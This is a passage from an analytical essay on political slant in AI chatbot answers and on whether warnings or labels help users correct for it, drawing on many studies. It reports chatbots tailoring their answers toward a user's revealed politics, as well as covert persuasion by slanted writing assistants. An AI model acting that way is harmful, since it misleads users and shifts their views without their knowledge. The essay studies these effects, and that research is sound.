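A reader can't correct an answer by subtracting any of these results from it. The Post found that 80% of very short answers left out the right's case. That can serve as a rough warning that an argument may be missing, though the figure was 16% in a rerun under more ordinary conditions. Neither percentage supplies the missing argument or shows how much its absence would sway a reader. To correct the jobs figure, a reader would need to know how much the chatbot overstates such figures, and none of these tests measured that.

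Users can cautiously conclude that if an American asks a mainstream chatbot a policy question and reveals nothing about herself, the answer is more likely to slant left than right. The leftward slant is probably smaller for Gemini than for ChatGPT.

That helps more when the lean is steadier across topics. The wary reader of the tax-credit report suspected a slant with an SD of 10,000 jobs but didn't know its direction, and her typical error was 7,500. Suppose she learned from a reliable study that her chatbot overstates such figures by 4,000 on average, and that the rest of the slant varies unpredictably from topic to topic. Her uncertainty about the slant would still have an SD of about 9,200, and her typical error would fall only to 7,200. If the average were 8,000 and the rest varied correspondingly less, her error would fall to 6,200. If she knew the slant of the particular answer, it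 would fall to 4,500.

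## Why a published lean may not fit the answer on the screen

A published lean is an average over many prompts, but a user has to correct a single answer. Everyone who buys a newspaper on a given morning gets the same text, and a paper's politics tend to change slowly. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, from the newsletter freesystems, almost 90% of the American urban dailies that covered politics in 1870 advertised a connection to a party, and neutral reporting spread only during the 20th century. A chatbot writes a new answer for every user, and its maker can change how it answers overnight.

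### Topic, language and wording

In *Clash of Languages* (2026), Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues asked 11 models to write about 14 topics in 16 languages. On each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages for one side, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the model's own "for" and "against" passages apart, then used it to place the neutral passages between the two. If a model's neutral passages on immigration are closer to its pro-immigration passages in Greek than in Thai, its slant depends on the language.

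Language accounted for 62% of the systematic differences between combinations, topic alone for 26%, and the choice of model for only 12%. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic. Two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together or in the reverse order on another, so a user can't learn a rule such as "answers in Turkish lean right".

These systematic differences made up only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% was among passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language, in response to differently worded prompts. Knowing the average for her exact model, topic and language would therefore reduce a user's typical error in predicting the position of a single passage by only about 6% (√0.88 ≈ 0.94). Even replacing "about" in a prompt with a synonym such as "regarding" moved the neutral position by 0.163 on the researchers' scale,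 which is more than changing the model did (0.085) but less than changing the language did (0.284).

Some of the 88% must be measurement error, since the classifier agreed only moderately with human raters about single passages. The method also scores each model between that model's own two poles, so it would not show that one model's entire range lies to the left of another's. The results are better evidence of how much answers vary than of which chatbot to choose.

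Other studies differ on how much language matters. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found the strongest left-libertarian lean in English, with more centrist or right-leaning answers in languages such as Turkish and Romanian. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found only marginal differences between English, Russian, French and Chinese on questions about rival countries. But *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* reports that Google's chatbot refused 90% of Urman and Makhortykh's Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin and 19% of their English ones. These results can all be right if the effect of language depends on the topic.

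A model's lean can also depend on the political role it has been told to play. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen-2.5 showed no clear differences between languages until the researchers gave it an Argentine political identity, such as Peronist or libertarian. Mistral Large showed differences without such an identity, but they disappeared once it was given one.

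### What the user has revealed

Most published leans come from prompts that contain no information about the person asking. But in Törnberg and Schimmel's study, one sentence identifying the asker as a conservative Republican moved the six models to the right. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* tested for the same effect in 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The scripted user first revealed a view in small talk, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The study counted an answer that took no side as a refusal, even if it explained both sides at length.

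| System | Abortion answers that took no side | Highest average for any group of users | Lowest average for any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 8.40 | 4.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 8.21 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 8.35 | 6.65 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 4.05 | 0.07 |

The averages include only answers that took a side. GPT's figures come from 649 such answers and Grok's from 122, so GPT's are much more reliable. Google's Gemma never took a side. Claude rarely did, except with strongly conservative users, where it took a side in 35% of its answers.

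GPT-5.5's answers on abortion averaged 6.79 when the user had revealed nothing. An ordinary test would give that figure as the model's lean on the issue, but strongly liberal and strongly conservative users both got quite different answers. Systems that refused the direct question could still slant the conversation. By the end of the small talk, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones.

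Correcting for a published lean can make a belief less accurate. Suppose a test shows that a chatbot overstates the jobs created by tax credits by 4,000 on average. A credit for employers would actually add 12,000 jobs, but when an opponent of the credit mentions her doubts, the chatbot tells her 9,000. If she subtracts the published 4,000, she gets 5,000, and her error grows from 3,000 jobs to 7,000.

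A user might do better to assume that the answer slants towards her own view, but the studies disagree about how far. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models moved about eight times as far for a conservative asker as for a progressive one, probably because their answers were already so far left that they had little room to move further left. In the scripted small talk about abortion, most systems moved more readily towards liberals. The shift also depends on how the user reveals her politics. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, which tested 13 models, found that a model that shifts a lot when users state an opinion doesn't necessarily shift much when they only state an identity. When users stated both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

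Ordinary personal details seem to matter much less. When Törnberg and Schimmel described the asker as a retiree filling in a postal survey, the models moved right only about a fifteenth as far as they did for the conservative Republican.

Some answers barely depend on the user. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics almost the same answers as they gave everyone else in the scripted conversations. Gemma took a side with sceptics only about half the time, but stayed close to the scientific consensus when it did. Grok scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the consensus when it had no information about the user, and 6.78 with strong sceptics. On whether pineapple belongs on pizza, all six systems moved towards the user's taste. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy rather than an inability to adapt,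 which means developers can change it.

### New versions and edited instructions

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Users noticed because the claims were off topic.

A change in the answer to a relevant question is much harder to spot. Brookings recounts that in July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version gave low birth rates as the answer. Someone who asked only on the second day would have had no reason to suspect a change.

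Other companies' models also change, though less dramatically. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered political quiz questions, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, often refused.

A new version can even change how it treats different users while its average stays nearly the same. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested that July. With refusals counted as 5, the average position on abortion went from 5.10 to 4.72. When Grok 3 took a side, its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones, though these figures are rough because it rarely did so. Grok 4.3 no longer sided with liberals, who got averages between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still sided with strong conservatives, at 0.83. A liberal user who had learned in February that Grok tended to agree with her about abortion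 would have been wrong to expect the same in July, and she could not have learned this from the average.

### Retrieved pages

When a chatbot searches the web, its answer also depends on what other people have published. In September 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested how often chatbots cite "pink slime", its term for partisan websites that pose as independent local news. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the account NewsGuard's analysts wrote for Politico. They chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues those sites had covered.

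Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites. The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24 answers) to 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24). In 7.7% of all answers, a pink slime site was the only source cited in the answer itself. Only one answer pointed out that a site it cited was partisan.

NewsGuard asked about subjects these sites had covered, so its finding doesn't mean that half of all election answers rely on such sites. The company also has a commercial interest in the problem. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) notes that NewsGuard sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

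The links under an answer don't help users much. The Juneau Independent is a local Alaska outlet that reported on partisan sites in the state's Senate race. One of those sites is the Alaska Independent, which is unrelated to the Juneau outlet. Another, the Alaska Navigator, belongs to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. A user who saw all three names could hardly guess which was the local paper. The Alaska Independent registered its website only on 30 May 2026, so no lean measured before then could reflect its influence.

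The direction of the slant can depend on who publishes most. The chatbots cited left-leaning pink slime sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, and NewsGuard's analysts suggest this may be because the left-leaning sites post far more often. A month later, the American broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about close House races. About half of its responses cited sites that looked like local news but promoted Democratic candidates, as Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate.

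Even the ranking of chatbots may change from one set of sites to another. In NPR's report *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) says that Google's products avoided promoting the sites. But in NewsGuard's test, Google's Gemini had cited pink slime in 41.7% of its answers.

NewsGuard measured only citations, and a slanted source doesn't always produce a slanted answer. Brookings found that Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet its answers placed it on the left in both political quizzes. A user who judged its slant by its citations would have corrected in the wrong direction.

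### What the answer leaves out

Omission is the hardest kind of slant to correct for, because the answer gives no sign of what is missing. Suppose a chatbot gives three arguments for the tax credit and one against. There may be only one good argument against it, or the chatbot may have left out two others. The text is the same in both cases, so users can't tell which is true by reading closely, and because of selection neglect many won't wonder whether anything was left out.

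*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* illustrates why a chatbot user may struggle to detect an omission. The researchers had an AI model write short news events containing evidence for both sides, then asked other models to comment on them. Three AI judges flagged comments that presented one side's facts but left out the other's. The judges could do this because they had the full event, whereas a chatbot user has only the comment.

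News outlets often report what their rivals leave out, as CNN did for the Fox viewers. Chatbots may leave out different things for different people, so that a supporter of the tax credit misses the objections and an opponent misses the benefits. Neither can see this difference from her own conversation alone.

A user who gets an outright refusal at least knows that something is missing. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, models refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for one, though three of the 11 models accounted for most of this.

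### How stable newspapers are by comparison

Newspapers aren't uniform either, so a reader who applied one lean to everything in a paper would often be wrong. A paper can have conservative editorials, a liberal columnist and news pages that resemble neither, and the news pages vary with the reporter. Outlets can also surprise people who know them, as The Denver Post did by endorsing Gore in 2000.

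But a newspaper labels much of this variation. Editorials have their own page and articles have bylines, so a regular reader can learn which columnists exaggerate. A chatbot's answer doesn't identify the system prompt behind it or show whether someone with other politics would have got a different answer to the same question.

Anyone can question a chatbot again, which is a large advantage over news outlets. Nobody can ask a newspaper to rewrite yesterday's report for a reader of the opposite party, but Törnberg and Schimmel did the equivalent with chatbots thousands of times. Researchers can also reuse old prompts to see whether a chatbot's slant has changed. Brookings copied the exact wording of a 2024 test by the researcher David Rozado and found that Grok had moved right while the other mainstream chatbots had hardly changed. Repeating questions can also reveal inconsistency, as when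 Brookings asked Gab's chatbot Arya each of 80 questions three times and its answers differed on 42.5% of them.

This makes an AI system easier to study than a newspaper in some respects, but the results don't always apply to what a user sees. Brookings turned off the chatbots' memory of earlier chats where it could, which is sensible in a test but removes something that can change an answer. Old versions also disappear. A library can keep every issue of a newspaper since 1960, but Grok 3 is no longer available for testing, and the Grok comparison was possible only because the researcher had saved his February conversations.

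### Which parts of the slant are stable enough to learn

The most stable part of a published lean is its general direction, which for mainstream chatbots is left of centre on contested American policy questions. That direction is a much weaker guide to the answers a chatbot gives someone who has spent an hour telling it what she thinks.

Users can also learn which topics deserve more suspicion. Amayuelas and colleagues had an AI judge compare each model's passages for and against a position. All 11 models were least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, so switching to another chatbot is unlikely to remove the problem. The judge rated 60 to 75% of the pairs on those three topics as even-handed, compared with 85.5% overall. When a pair was uneven, it favoured the "for" side 11.5 times as often as the "against" side. On these topics, the "for" side supported gender policies,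 migration and environmental policies, which is broadly the liberal position in the United States. But the models favoured the "for" side in general, so some of this is agreeableness rather than politics. Other AI judges found fewer uneven pairs but agreed on the topics and the direction.

A user who has learned that chatbots lean left should not adjust the chatbots' answers on the causes of climate change to the right, because on such well-established facts the adjustment would move her away from the evidence.

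The size of the slant varies too much between a chatbot's answers for users to learn it from experience. It depends on the wording of the question and sometimes on what the user has revealed, and a new version or a newly launched website can change it without notice. A newspaper reader can estimate a paper's slant over years of reading, but a chatbot user needs information about the specific answer she is reading.

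## What happens when users are told about the slant

Fisher and colleagues couldn't determine whether noticing a slant protects people, partly because they couldn't control who noticed it. Other researchers have since avoided this problem by warning randomly chosen users and comparing them with the rest. In two studies the warned users changed their minds less, while in another the warnings made no difference. But changing one's mind less is an improvement only if the chatbot is misleading, and in one of these studies it argued for what most economists believe.

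Psychologists call this kind of warning *forewarning* and have studied it since at least 1961. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined the results of earlier experiments in which people expected to hear an argument against their own view. These people tended to resist the argument once they heard it. An earlier review by Benoit, covering 12 studies, found an average correlation of 0.18 between warning and resistance, or roughly 0.37 SD. Before hearing the argument, however, warned people sometimes moved *towards* it, mainly on subjects that mattered little to them. Wood and Quinn think that people dislike feeling gullible, and that shifting their opinion in advance spares them the embarrassment of being persuaded later. In some experiments, people went back to their original opinion when the researchers cancelled the argument.

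People who are warned about persuasion can resist it in more than one way. If they know the topic and the speaker's side, they can prepare. Wood and Quinn cite work, including Petty and Cacioppo's from 1977, in which people who cared about the topic used the time beforehand to think of arguments for their own view and against the speaker's. If they know only that someone wants to persuade them, they may resist because they feel their freedom to make up their own minds is threatened, which takes no thought about the topic.

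In both cases people defend the opinion they already had, whether or not it is right. The forewarning experiments measured only how far opinions moved, so they can't show whether warned people became more accurate.

### Warnings before a conversation

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested what happens when people learn that ChatGPT may be biased against their party. They asked 2,414 Americans about six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and 93% held at least one. In the final sample, 2,144 people each discussed one of these beliefs that they held with GPT-4.1 over three rounds of messages. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without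 making anything up.

Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read a neutral caution stating that no AI system is perfectly neutral and that the companies use techniques to reduce bias, and advising them to treat the answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".

The remaining participants read that ChatGPT could be biased against their side because its training data contained a lot of material from the other side. Republicans were told about left-leaning material from mainstream media and academic sources, and Democrats about right-leaning material from cable news and X. Half of these participants also read about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he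 had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from the opposing party, and both the photographs and the donations were real.

| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Some bias is possible, and the companies try to reduce it | About 1.17 | About 2%, indistinguishable from zero |
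| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% |

The figure for the neutral caution comes from the supplement to an earlier version of the study, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. Its margin of error includes a reduction of about a sixth, but both partisan warnings clearly had more effect. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, 22.1% gave it up entirely after reading the strongest warning, which was about Altman, compared with 34.4% of those who had read nothing beforehand. Even with that warning, ChatGPT kept nearly three-quarters of its average effect.

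People who got the strongest warning wrote more and argued more than the control group, but were not measurably more dismissive. To measure arguing and dismissiveness, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another AI model compare the conversations in pairs and judge which person showed more of each. The dismissiveness scores were less reliable, so the finding on dismissiveness is weaker. The extra arguing resembles what Petty and Cacioppo saw, except that here people could argue with the persuader directly.

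The strongest warning also made people less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again (by 0.20 SD) and slightly less trusting of chatbots in general (by 0.10 SD). DiGiuseppe and Robison caution that they tested one short conversation with one model in one country.

A message that mentioned no party had a larger effect in Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may emphasise one side of an issue, and can be prompted "to persuade or manipulate". This fairly described what followed, because the researchers had told the model to change participants' minds.

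Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In one, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measures were their answers to questions about denser building and zoning, and their choice of whether $100 should go to a charity that fights gentrification or one that promotes zoning reform. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 subjects, such as the minimum wage, the death penalty or support for Israel, with Grok 4.5. The model argued against the participant's opinion, or took a random side if the participant started near the middle.

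Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. On a 100-point scale, warned people moved 1.8 points less in the housing experiment and about 3.2 points less in the Grok experiment, although the Grok result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The estimated size of the reduction depends on the averaging method. When Orchinik and Rand averaged in points instead of percentages, unwarned participants moved 8.4 points and the warning reduced this by 2.1, which is about a quarter rather than a half. The two methods weight topics differently depending on how far people moved on them. The true percentage could also be higher, because the model mostly argued against people's starting opinions, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has persuaded them. This drift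 affects warned and unwarned people alike, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but it inflates the total movement that the reduction is divided by to get the percentage.

Some participants in the Grok experiment also learned which way the model would argue. They read the general warning, followed by a sentence such as "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" and the statement in question. Their attitudes moved 3.5 points less than those of unwarned participants, almost the same reduction as with the general warning alone (p = 0.86, meaning that chance would usually produce a difference at least this large if the extra sentence had no effect). Judging by the published figures, the margin of error on the difference between the two warnings is about 3 points either way. That is nearly as large as the effect of the general warning, so knowing the direction could have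 helped a good deal without producing a detectable difference.

General trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, too little to distinguish from chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion. But the trust question was very broad. Someone could become suspicious of everything a chatbot says about politics, including what is true, and still trust it to fix a spreadsheet.

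More people dropped out of the Grok experiment after the directional warning (11.6%) than in the control group (7.9%), but excluding everyone who got that warning lowers the overall reduction only to 46%. A more important limitation is that Orchinik and Rand chose issues with reasonable arguments on both sides. They note that warnings may affect factual beliefs differently, and that their effect on beneficial persuasion still needs testing. DiGiuseppe and Robison had already run a similar test with a different warning.

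### Warnings to people who write with AI

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour one side. The researchers had to repeat these instructions throughout the text because the model otherwise followed the opinion of anyone who argued strongly for the other side.

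The assistant changed what people wrote and, to a lesser extent, what they thought. Participants with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as those without one to argue that social media is good for society. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in both directions. Laziness doesn't fully explain the change in the writing, since people wrote 63% of their sentences without any help, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post were affected.

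Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose opinion matched the slant said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Among those whose opinion it contradicted, 30% said so, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

Several of the same researchers then tested whether a warning would help. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Of these, 1,485 wrote an essay about standardised testing in schools, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). Some had an assistant that favoured the tests and suggested phrases of about 24 words. Others read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without its help, and a control group had neither.

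On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than the control group did. The list of arguments had a smaller effect, so the arguments alone don't account for the whole shift. The roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions also shifted. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

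In the other experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier to track how each person changed. They warned some people about the assistant's bias before the task and others right after it. Opinions in both groups shifted about as much as they did without any warning. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that nothing helped. Because the participants were divided among several groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the researchers had expected a clear one.

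### Why warnings reduced persuasion in some studies and not in others

People may resist an argument they are reading more easily than one they are helping to write. A chatbot that argues for a tax credit gives the user something to object to, and the participants who had read about Altman did object more. A writing assistant finishes the user's sentence, and if she accepts the words, she would have to disagree with her own essay to object to them.

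Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for the shift in opinion. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from what they have written, or find that the assistant's arguments come to mind more easily afterwards. All three would help explain why telling people about the slant afterwards failed, because they have still written the essay and still remember the arguments. The people who shifted without accepting any suggestions fit the third explanation best, but seeing the suggestions could also have changed what they wrote, so their shift doesn't rule out the other two.

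The wording of the warnings may also matter. Orchinik and Rand's participants read that a model might be trying to manipulate them. DiGiuseppe and Robison's neutral caution described bias as a remaining flaw that the companies were working to fix, which may have been reassuring. Science News likens the warning in the autocomplete study to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, although Williams-Ceci told Dolan that it alerted people to a bias in the suggestions. But a warning can work without alleging manipulation, since the milder partisan warning attributed ChatGPT's slant only to its training data and still reduced persuasion by 23%.

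That warning did imply a threat to the reader's party. It reduced how much people changed their minds by 0.24 points more than the neutral caution did, and adding Altman's politics raised that difference to 0.32. But such a threat isn't necessary either, since Orchinik and Rand's general warning didn't mention parties. The effective warnings all gave people a reason to think the chatbot might be working against them, which a notice that AI is imperfect doesn't do.

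This is a guess, because the studies also differed in their subjects, their models and how they measured opinions. Researchers could test it by giving Orchinik and Rand's warning to people writing with a slanted assistant. If the warning failed there too, the act of writing would be the more likely explanation. If it worked, the earlier warnings were probably too mild. Williams-Ceci's team suspects that timing is part of the problem and that a warning might have to appear alongside each suggestion. Naaman himself writes down his thoughts before he asks AI for help.

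### Whether warned users correct or only discount

DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants heard arguments for a view that most economists accept, so the warning left them further from the best available evidence than they would have been without it. Some of the six topics are open to dispute, such as whether a government should manage its budget like a household, which is partly a question of values. But experts have an answer to whether tax cuts pay for themselves, and a reader correcting for slant in the chatbot's answers would have had little to correct.

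The warnings also gave Democrats and Republicans opposite accounts of the same model. If mainstream chatbots lean left on American policy questions, as most tests indicate, the Democrats got the less accurate account. Yet the warnings' accuracy made no noticeable difference to their effect. The estimated reduction in persuasion was larger among Democrats than among Republicans, though the difference was well within chance and the study was too small to compare the parties precisely. In the debriefing, DiGiuseppe and Robison told all participants that research on the direction of AI bias was still inconclusive.

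An argument should be more convincing when it goes against its source's known slant, which is why a left-leaning newspaper's endorsement of a Republican is so informative. Likewise, a Republican who supports rent control should find ChatGPT's argument that rent control harms the supply of affordable housing more convincing after being warned that ChatGPT leans left. DiGiuseppe and Robison checked whether it mattered if a participant's mistaken belief fitted their party's position, and the warnings still reduced persuasion when they took this into account. Their classification is rough, because it counts the belief that trade deficits are bad as out of line with Republican policy, although Trump has campaigned on it for years. Still, the result suggests that people treated the warning as a reason to resist whatever ChatGPT said next, without working out which way to adjust.

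Orchinik and Rand's result is harder to interpret. Knowing the direction of a slant should help readers correct for it, but a sentence telling participants the direction didn't measurably help them. The sentence may have told them little new, because the model argued openly for one side and its direction was soon obvious.

The model also usually argued against what the participant already believed, and in that situation correcting and discounting look much alike. For example, the tax-credit reader starts from a guess of 0 jobs and would end up at 9,600 after an unslanted report of 12,000. The table shows where she ends up after different reports if she gets no warning, if a warning makes her discount by 28%, and if she corrects by the amount the warning states.

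| The chatbot's figure | What the warning tells her | No warning | Discounts by 28% | Corrects as told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (too high by 8,000) | Too high by 8,000 (true) | 16,000 | 11,500 | 9,600 |
| 4,000 (too low by 8,000) | Too low by 8,000 (true) | 3,200 | 2,300 | 9,600 |
| 12,000 (unslanted) | Too high by 8,000 (false) | 9,600 | 6,900 | 3,200 |
| 12,000 (unslanted) | Too low by 8,000 (false) | 9,600 | 6,900 | 16,000 |

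When the chatbot's figure is too high, a true warning makes her move less whether she discounts or corrects. Most of Orchinik and Rand's participants were in this position, since the slant pushed them away from their starting opinion. When the figure is too low, a true warning should make her move further if she corrects, from 3,200 to 9,600, whereas she moves less if she discounts. Research on warnings has concentrated on the first case, where the two responses are hardest to tell apart.

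Discounting brings her closer to 9,600 only in the first row. Suppose the chatbot's figures were too high by 8,000 as often as they were too low by 8,000, and the rest were unslanted. A 28% discount would then reduce her average error only if fewer than 40% of the figures were unslanted. The last two rows also show that a false warning does more harm to someone who believes it and corrects than to someone who only discounts. When information about a chatbot's slant is poor, discounting may be safer than correcting, though it is still a mistake.

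Users may still be able to correct for slant, since no warning in these experiments told them how large it was. Unlike the Argentine households, they had no amount to subtract. They had a reason for suspicion, sometimes the direction of the slant, and an argument in words, and they used these mostly to keep their original opinions.

### The missing experiment

Orchinik and Rand call for interventions that make people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general. To test whether a warning does this, researchers would have to vary both the warning and the slant of the answer, then measure how close people come to the truth.

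Such an experiment needs politically charged questions with established numerical answers that most people don't know, such as what share of the federal budget goes to foreign aid or how much a past tax credit affected employment. Participants would first estimate the answer and say how sure they were. They would then read a chatbot's answer that was balanced, slanted to the left or slanted to the right. To measure the size of each slant, the researchers would beforehand show the versions to a separate group, with no warning about slant, and compare the estimates of people who read each slanted answer with those of people who read the balanced one.

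Before the answer, each participant would also get no message, a general caution, a warning that the answer slants left by a stated amount, or a warning that it slants right by that amount. Combining the three answers with these four conditions gives twelve groups. Among the groups given a directional warning, the warning would be true in some, describe a slant that isn't there in others, and name the wrong side in the rest.

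The main measure would be the distance between each person's final estimate and the average estimate of people who read the balanced answer without a warning, which is where full correction would leave them. The distance from the true figure also matters, because people's estimates can be wrong even after they read a balanced answer. For both measures, researchers should count errors in either direction, so that someone who overcorrects doesn't appear to have improved.

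If people discount AI answers when warned of a slant, they should stay closer to their first estimate after every warning, whatever the answer. If they correct for the slant, their estimates should shift to the right after a warning of a left slant and to the left after a warning of a right slant, even when this takes them further from their first estimate. The most revealing participants would therefore be those whose existing view the slant favours. A Democrat who learns that an answer slants left can correct only by moving away from her own side, and the hostile media effect gives reason to doubt that many people would. If people corrected only for slants against their own side, even accurate warnings could push the two parties further apart.

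DiGiuseppe and Robison planned for 500 people per group so that they could detect an effect of 0.15 SD. Twelve groups of that size would require 6,000 people. The researchers would need about twice as many to compare, with the same precision, a warning's effect when answers are slanted and its effect when they are balanced, because each effect has its own margin of error. They would also need to debrief participants carefully about the false warnings. Participants in the autocomplete study kept their new opinions after learning about the bias, so the researchers should check that the debriefing works.

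Another version could slant the answers only by leaving out facts, so that every remaining sentence is true. People may be able to correct a number but only discount an argument. Questions of value have no true figure to score against, so the researchers could instead ask participants to state the strongest case for each side and see whether the warning helped them find the one the answer left out.

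## Labels, disclosures and rules that could tell users about slant

The warnings in those experiments gave people a reason to be suspicious, and sometimes the direction of the slant, but never its size. A *label*, a standing mark that shows a source's lean, reliability or origin, could include the size and would appear with every answer. To correct an answer, a user would need to know from the label which way the answer slants and how far. Since a chatbot's slant varies with the subject and can change overnight, she would also need to know which topics and version the label covers, and when somebody last tested the chatbot.

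Some of this information is more useful than the rest. In the tax-credit example, the wary reader suspects a slant with an SD of 10,000 jobs but doesn't know its direction, and her typical error is 7,500 jobs. The table shows how much each label would reduce that error if she used it well.

| What the label tells her | Typical error (jobs) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,500 |
| This chatbot's figures are too high by 4,000 on average | 7,200 |
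| Which way this answer slants, correct three times in four | 7,200 |
| Which way this answer slants, correct nine times in ten | 6,800 |
| Which way this answer slants, always correct | 6,200 |
| Which way this answer slants and by how much | 4,500 |

An arrow that always shows the correct direction of the slant in the answer on the screen helps her much more than knowing the chatbot's exact average slant. If the arrow shows that the figure is too high, she can expect it to be about 8,000 (0.80 SDs) too high, and the SD of her uncertainty about the slant falls from 10,000 to 6,000. But an arrow that is wrong a quarter of the time helps her no more than the average does.

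A more specific average might not help much either. If job figures varied as the passages did in the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, a label that accounted for the model, topic and language would reduce her error only to 7,300.

### Labels on news

Readers have been able to look up the political lean of news outlets for years. *Political bias indicators and perceptions of news* describes rating sites such as AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check, and browser extensions that show an article's lean beside its search result. It also notes that there is little information about how readers use these indicators.

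Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues (2022), in *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, compared three kinds of label. They gave 985 Americans one slanted article each, on abortion or gun laws. The liberal articles came from HuffPost and The Washington Post and the conservative ones from Breitbart, but the researchers didn't name the outlets. Each participant got a random combination of three aids, or none:

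- a message before the article that began "Beware of biased news coverage" and gave an example of one-sided language
- highlighting of slanted words in the text, with an explanation when the reader moved the cursor over them
- a bar after the article that placed its source between left and right, based on AllSides' rating

The highlighting raised readers' ratings of the article's bias by about 0.3 SD, and the message raised them by about 0.2 SD. The left-right bar had no clear effect on these ratings (p = 0.11). Readers who saw the bar did place liberal articles further left and conservative articles further right, but they didn't judge the article to be less fair or trustworthy. They weren't necessarily wrong, because an article can take a side and still be fair. The bar may also have added little, since people recognised the articles' politics well enough without it.

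With or without the aids, readers saw more bias in articles from the other side than in articles from their own. If the same happened with chatbots, a Democrat and a Republican could read the same label and still disagree about how slanted the answer was.

The aids didn't affect readers' attitudes to abortion or gun laws, but neither did the articles, so there was no shift for a label to undo. Because all four articles were slanted, Spinde and colleagues say they don't know whether the message and the highlighting would also help readers recognise an article with little bias. If the aids made people see bias everywhere, they would encourage readers to discount those articles too.

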